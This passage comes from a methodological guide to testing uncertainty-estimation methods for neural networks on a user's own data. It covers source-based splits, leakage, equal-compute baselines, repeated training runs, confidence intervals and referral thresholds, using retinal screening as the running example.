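It is harder to show that the field as a whole has favoured methods that suit its benchmarks. For accuracy, there is good evidence that models have not adapted to the particular test images, because accuracy on ImageNet's own test images predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Methods may still have adapted to photographs from the web in general. Fang and colleagues found that, for four of the six tasks, a network's average score on their other real datasets predicted its rank better than its ImageNet score did, although they consider it unclear whether researchers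 have over-optimised for ImageNet.

A test set can also depend on the network used to build it. ImageNet-A, for example, contains only photographs that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than this ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while for more accurate models each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Such a set partly measures how far a model's mistakes differ from those of the network used to select the images.

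## Testing a method on the data it will be used on

Because the ranking of methods can change from one dataset to another, users need to compare methods on their own data. The order of the steps matters, since an early mistake, such as splitting the images at random, can make every later result too optimistic. For example, a hospital might want a network to grade retinal photographs and refer the doubtful ones to a doctor.

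### Stating the decision

The hospital should first write down which decision the uncertainty will support, because a method that is good at detecting images unlike the training data may be bad at giving wrong predictions higher uncertainty than correct ones. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* describes two ways to set a goal for referring uncertain cases to doctors. A clinic can choose the accuracy it needs on the images the network keeps, such as 95%, and find the lowest referral rate that achieves it. Or, if its doctors can review at most 20% of patients, it can set the referral rate at 20% and find the accuracy it can expect on the rest.

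Two common errors are picking the measure after seeing the results and using one that ignores referral. Overall AUC, for example, ignores referral and did not reveal the failed referrals in India. Accuracy also counts a missed disease and a false alarm equally, so a clinic that considers one worse needs a measure that weights them differently.

### Splitting by source

If the network will be used on images from new hospitals, cameras, places or years, the test images should come from sources absent from the training set. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) splits its tissue slides by hospital and its wildlife photographs by camera (323 in total). For the wildlife photographs, it also provides test images from the training cameras, so users can measure how much performance drops at new ones.

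A random split puts images from the same patient or scanner in both the training and test sets, so the network can score well by recognising the patient or scanner. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) reports that one classifier of leukemia images had an AUROC of 0.920 with a random split and 0.880 when no patient was in both sets. That classifier used fixed image features. A network trained on the images themselves might gain more from the overlap, but the study did not test this.

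Deleting the hospital's name from the data does not prevent leakage between sites. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) lists other traces of the site, including device settings, image reconstruction software and the share of patients with the disease. According to the guide, a split that mixes sites is acceptable if the model will be used at the same mix of established sites.

Checking results by source after a random split is only a partial remedy. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026) split single cells from several donors and laboratories at random, then found that accuracy did not vary by donor or laboratory. This makes it unlikely that a few donors were much harder than the rest, but it does not show how the network would perform on a new donor, because the training set could also contain cells from the test donors.

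Results from one new hospital may not hold at others. Jaskari and colleagues found that referral helped in Finland and France but not in India, so a test in only one of those countries would have been misleading. A user with data from several hospitals can leave out each one in turn and report its results separately.

### Deciding what shifted data may be used for

Before training, the user should decide whether to use images from the new source to choose settings. In the retinal tests, using some Indian images this way changed the ranking of the methods, so any report of results should state whether such images were used. A user without such images can choose settings on images from a hospital left out of training, but can't also use that hospital for the final test.

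Even if no test image enters the training set, repeatedly looking at the test results can influence the choice of model, threshold or measure. Suppose 12 methods all have a true accuracy of 90%, and each measured accuracy has a standard error of one point. If the measurement errors were independent, the best of the 12 would score about 91.6% on average, so someone who picked it and reported its score on the same images would overstate its accuracy. *Model validation in machine learning* recommends making these choices on separate validation data, and also splitting that data by patient or site when the model could exploit similarities within a group.

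### Baselines at equal compute

Every comparison should include a single network with temperature scaling, because scaling alone may explain a Bayesian method's better likelihood or Brier score. With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change the referral curve.

The comparison should also include a deep ensemble that uses the same amount of computation as the method under test. Band and colleagues note that papers often compare ensembles with single models instead. The amount of computation can be matched on training or on prediction time. A method that trains once and makes 30 passes per image needs less training than an ensemble of five networks, but six times as many passes. For a service that trains once and screens millions of images, the comparison should match prediction time, while a laboratory with few images may care more about training.

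Tuning also counts towards the compute budget. Trying ten dropout rates takes ten training runs, which is enough to train an ensemble of ten ordinary networks with default settings.

### Repeating the training

Training the same method twice gives different networks, so one run can misrepresent the method. *A Tale of Two Variances* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) measured how much results vary between runs on six regression datasets, using networks with two hidden layers. For each method and each training-set size from 10 to 2,000, the researchers drew 50 random training sets, trained on each and computed the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) on the same test set. The table shows how much one run's CRPS typically differed from the average of all 50 on the Seoul bicycle-hire data, at the training-set size where each method was least stable.

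| Method | Training examples | Typical error of one run | Runs within 10% of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 100 | 93.6% | 5.9% |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 100 | 91.4% | 16.4% |
| Bayes by Backprop | 30 | 18.6% | 55.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 30 | 16.7% | 65.8% |

Averaging five networks barely made the results more stable, and more data did not always help. The ensemble's average CRPS worsened from 0.74 with 30 examples to 1.11 with 100, then improved to 0.45 with 500.

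Zhan and colleagues attribute the instability partly to the loss function. When a network learns both a mean and a noise variance, the gradient that corrects the mean is divided by the predicted variance, so a network that predicts too much noise corrects its mean too slowly. Weakening this effect made the results of single networks much more regular on three datasets, while restarts and longer training helped only partly. It is less clear why dropout was stable. Zhan and colleagues explain it by saying that dropout networks do not learn a variance in this way, but their appendix describes all the methods as having a variance output.

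The same team found no such peaks on four two-class datasets scored with the Brier score. Image classifiers may therefore be less erratic, but they still need repeated runs. In the quarter of classification settings with the most variable results, a single run was off by 14% to 18% on average. Averaging five independent runs would cut the typical error by slightly more than half. Where possible, repeats should vary both the training sample and the random seed, because these experiments varied both.

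### Referral curves and scores by subgroup

The main results should be a proper score and a curve of accuracy against referral rate, both for all images together and separately for each hospital, camera or patient group. An overall average can hide a group for which the network works badly. For example, on the satellite images in WILDS, Koh and colleagues report 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

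Plotting the uncertainty of correct and incorrect predictions separately also helps. When Band and colleagues did this for severe retinopathy, they found that the MAP network and two variational methods gave low uncertainty to many cases they had missed. A clinic relying on those estimates would not have referred these patients. Uncertainty can also be high everywhere, which gives little help in deciding which cases to refer. Saran and colleagues found that Monte Carlo dropout responded well to unusual data in DNA and RNA sequences but was uncertain about every cell in the single-cell data.

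Gheiji, Elyassirad and colleagues (2026), in *UQMIA*, provide free, working notebooks that compute calibration, referral curves and out-of-distribution detection on children's chest X-rays.

### How large a difference can be trusted

A test set is a sample, so the measured accuracy differs from the accuracy on all future patients. With 70% of the 2,929 Indian retinal images referred, a network keeps about 879. If it classifies 90% of them correctly, the 95% confidence interval is

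$$0.90 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{879}} = 0.90 \pm 0.020$$

The true accuracy could plausibly be between 88% and 92%. Four of the 12 RETINA methods scored between 89.5% and 90.1% at this referral rate, so their order is weak evidence of which is more accurate.

The standard errors published with those scores reflect only the variation between six training seeds, so they omit the uncertainty from sampling the test images. Band and colleagues report an accuracy of 94.0% for the mean-field ensemble, with a standard error of 0.3 points. Sampling the test images would alone give a standard error of about 0.8 points.

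The formula assumes independent images and works only for proportions such as accuracy. The bootstrap applies more widely. It draws a new test set of the same size from the existing images with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats both steps thousands of times. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval. If some patients have several images, the user should draw patients instead of images.

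*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of interval in simulations based on real medical imaging results. This version of the bootstrap, the percentile bootstrap, was the most dependable overall and usually took seconds. The Wilson interval was better for accuracy on fewer than about 25 images. A classification test typically needed about 250 images for an interval 0.1 wide from end to end, and many subgroups will have fewer. The intervals failed mostly on test sets with very unequal class sizes.

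To compare two methods, the user should test both on the same images. Images that are easy or hard for both then cancel out, and only those that exactly one method classifies correctly matter. If $b$ images are correct only under method A and $c$ only under method B, out of $n$, then

$$\text{difference} = \frac{b - c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

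Suppose A classifies 791 of 879 images correctly and B classifies 773, a difference of 2.0 percentage points. The table shows how the conclusion depends on how often the two methods disagree.

| Comparison | Only A correct | Only B correct | 95% interval for the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same images, few disagreements | 40 | 22 | 0.3 to 3.8 |
| Same images, many disagreements | 69 | 51 | −0.4 to 4.5 |
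| Different images for each method | – | – | −0.9 to 5.0 |

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) uses the same counts to calculate the probability that the apparent winner is no better. Its formula gives about 1% for the first row and 5% for the second.

They applied it to 43 classification papers from a leading medical imaging conference, and this probability was above 5% in 86% of them. The papers did not report how often two methods were both right, so the team estimated this from other data, and its conclusion held under a range of estimates. Across the conference's classification papers, the median gap between the two best methods was one percentage point of accuracy, and the median test set had 500 images. Reliable evidence for a gap that small would require at least eight times as many images.

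Referral complicates the comparison because the two methods keep different images. The bootstrap can handle this if each repeat resamples all 2,929 images, reapplies both methods' referral rules and records the difference in accuracy. For an average score without referral, such as the negative log-likelihood, resampling the per-image differences between the two methods' scores is enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes this paired bootstrap, warns that a wide interval containing zero may mean there is too little data, not that the methods are equal.

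### Rankings that change with the training set

Intervals computed from the test images treat the trained networks as fixed. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, their second paper from April 2026, Zhan, Hu and colleagues studied how rankings depend on the training data. They compared six methods on one synthetic and four real regression datasets. At each training size, they trained every method on the same 50 random subsets and scored it by CRPS on a fixed test set. They then used a statistical model to separate each method's average score from the variation between runs and the effect of an easy or hard training subset. The table gives the resulting probability that Monte Carlo dropout has a better average score than a deep ensemble.

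| Training examples | Energy | Yacht | Concrete | Kin8nm (robot arm) | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.02 | – | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 500 | – | – | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the Energy data, dropout is almost certainly better than the ensemble with 50 training examples and almost certainly worse with 200, but the gap at 200 is small, with average scores of 0.095 for dropout and 0.090 for the ensemble. A team that chooses a method in a pilot study should therefore repeat the comparison on the full training set.

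A probability near 1 concerns the averages over many runs, so a new pair of runs could still come out the other way. The paper's minimum detectable difference is the true gap at which a new experiment would show the methods in the right order with a chosen probability, here 80%:

$$\text{MDD} = z\,\sigma_{\text{pred}}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{pred}}^2 = \mathrm{Var}(\mu_A - \mu_B) + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2$$

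The first variance is the remaining uncertainty about the gap between the two average scores, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$. The other two are how much each method's score varies between runs. For 80%, $z$ is 0.84. The paper's appendix gives 1.28, the value for 90%, but the published results fit 0.84.

On the synthetic data with 50 examples, the observed gap was 0.015, smaller than the minimum detectable difference of 0.021. Dropout almost certainly had the better average, but a new experiment would show this only 72% of the time. Zhan and colleagues needed at least 200 training examples to raise that figure to 80%.

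Detection in this sense is a weak standard, because it requires only that the better method come out ahead, which either method would do half the time if the two were equal. The results imply a $\sigma_{\text{pred}}$ of about 0.025, so ranking the methods correctly 95% of the time would take a gap of 1.645 × 0.025 = 0.041. Averaging five training runs of each method would reduce the minimum detectable difference to about 0.01, below the observed gap.

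SWAG failed to converge in 42% of the runs with 30 synthetic examples, and the reported scores omit those runs, so its results in this study need extra care. In a user's own test, a failed run should count against the method. The study covers only regression with small networks of two hidden layers, so it does not show how often rankings reverse for image classifiers or large pretrained models.

### Setting the referral threshold and checking it in use

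Benchmarks rank a whole test set by uncertainty and refer a fixed share of it. A clinic sees patients one at a time, so it needs a fixed uncertainty cutoff, which it should choose on validation images. The share of patients referred can then change. Most RETINA methods were more certain about the Indian images than the US ones, so a cutoff chosen in the United States would tend to refer a smaller share of patients in India.

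The clinic should also allow for sampling error. If its target is 95% accuracy and the network is right on 96% of 879 kept images, the interval runs from 94.7% to 97.3%, which is not quite enough to show that the network meets the target. Referring more patients does not always help. Band and colleagues found that the AUC of the single mean-field network in India rose from 91.4 to 93.8 when they referred half the images, but fell to 93.0 when they referred 70%.

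After deployment, doctors see the referred images but not the ones the network keeps, so confident errors can go unnoticed. The clinic therefore needs doctors to grade a random sample of the kept images. If they grade 200 and the network's accuracy is 90%, the interval is about four points either way. A sample of that size would reveal a fall to 80% but probably not a fall to 88%. The referral rate is easier to monitor because it needs no labels, but a steady rate is weak evidence that accuracy has held, because networks can be confidently wrong about new patients. A new camera or a change in the patient population is a reason to repeat the check. If accuracy has fallen, the clinic can use the new labels to reset the cutoff, but it then needs a fresh sample to test the new cutoff.
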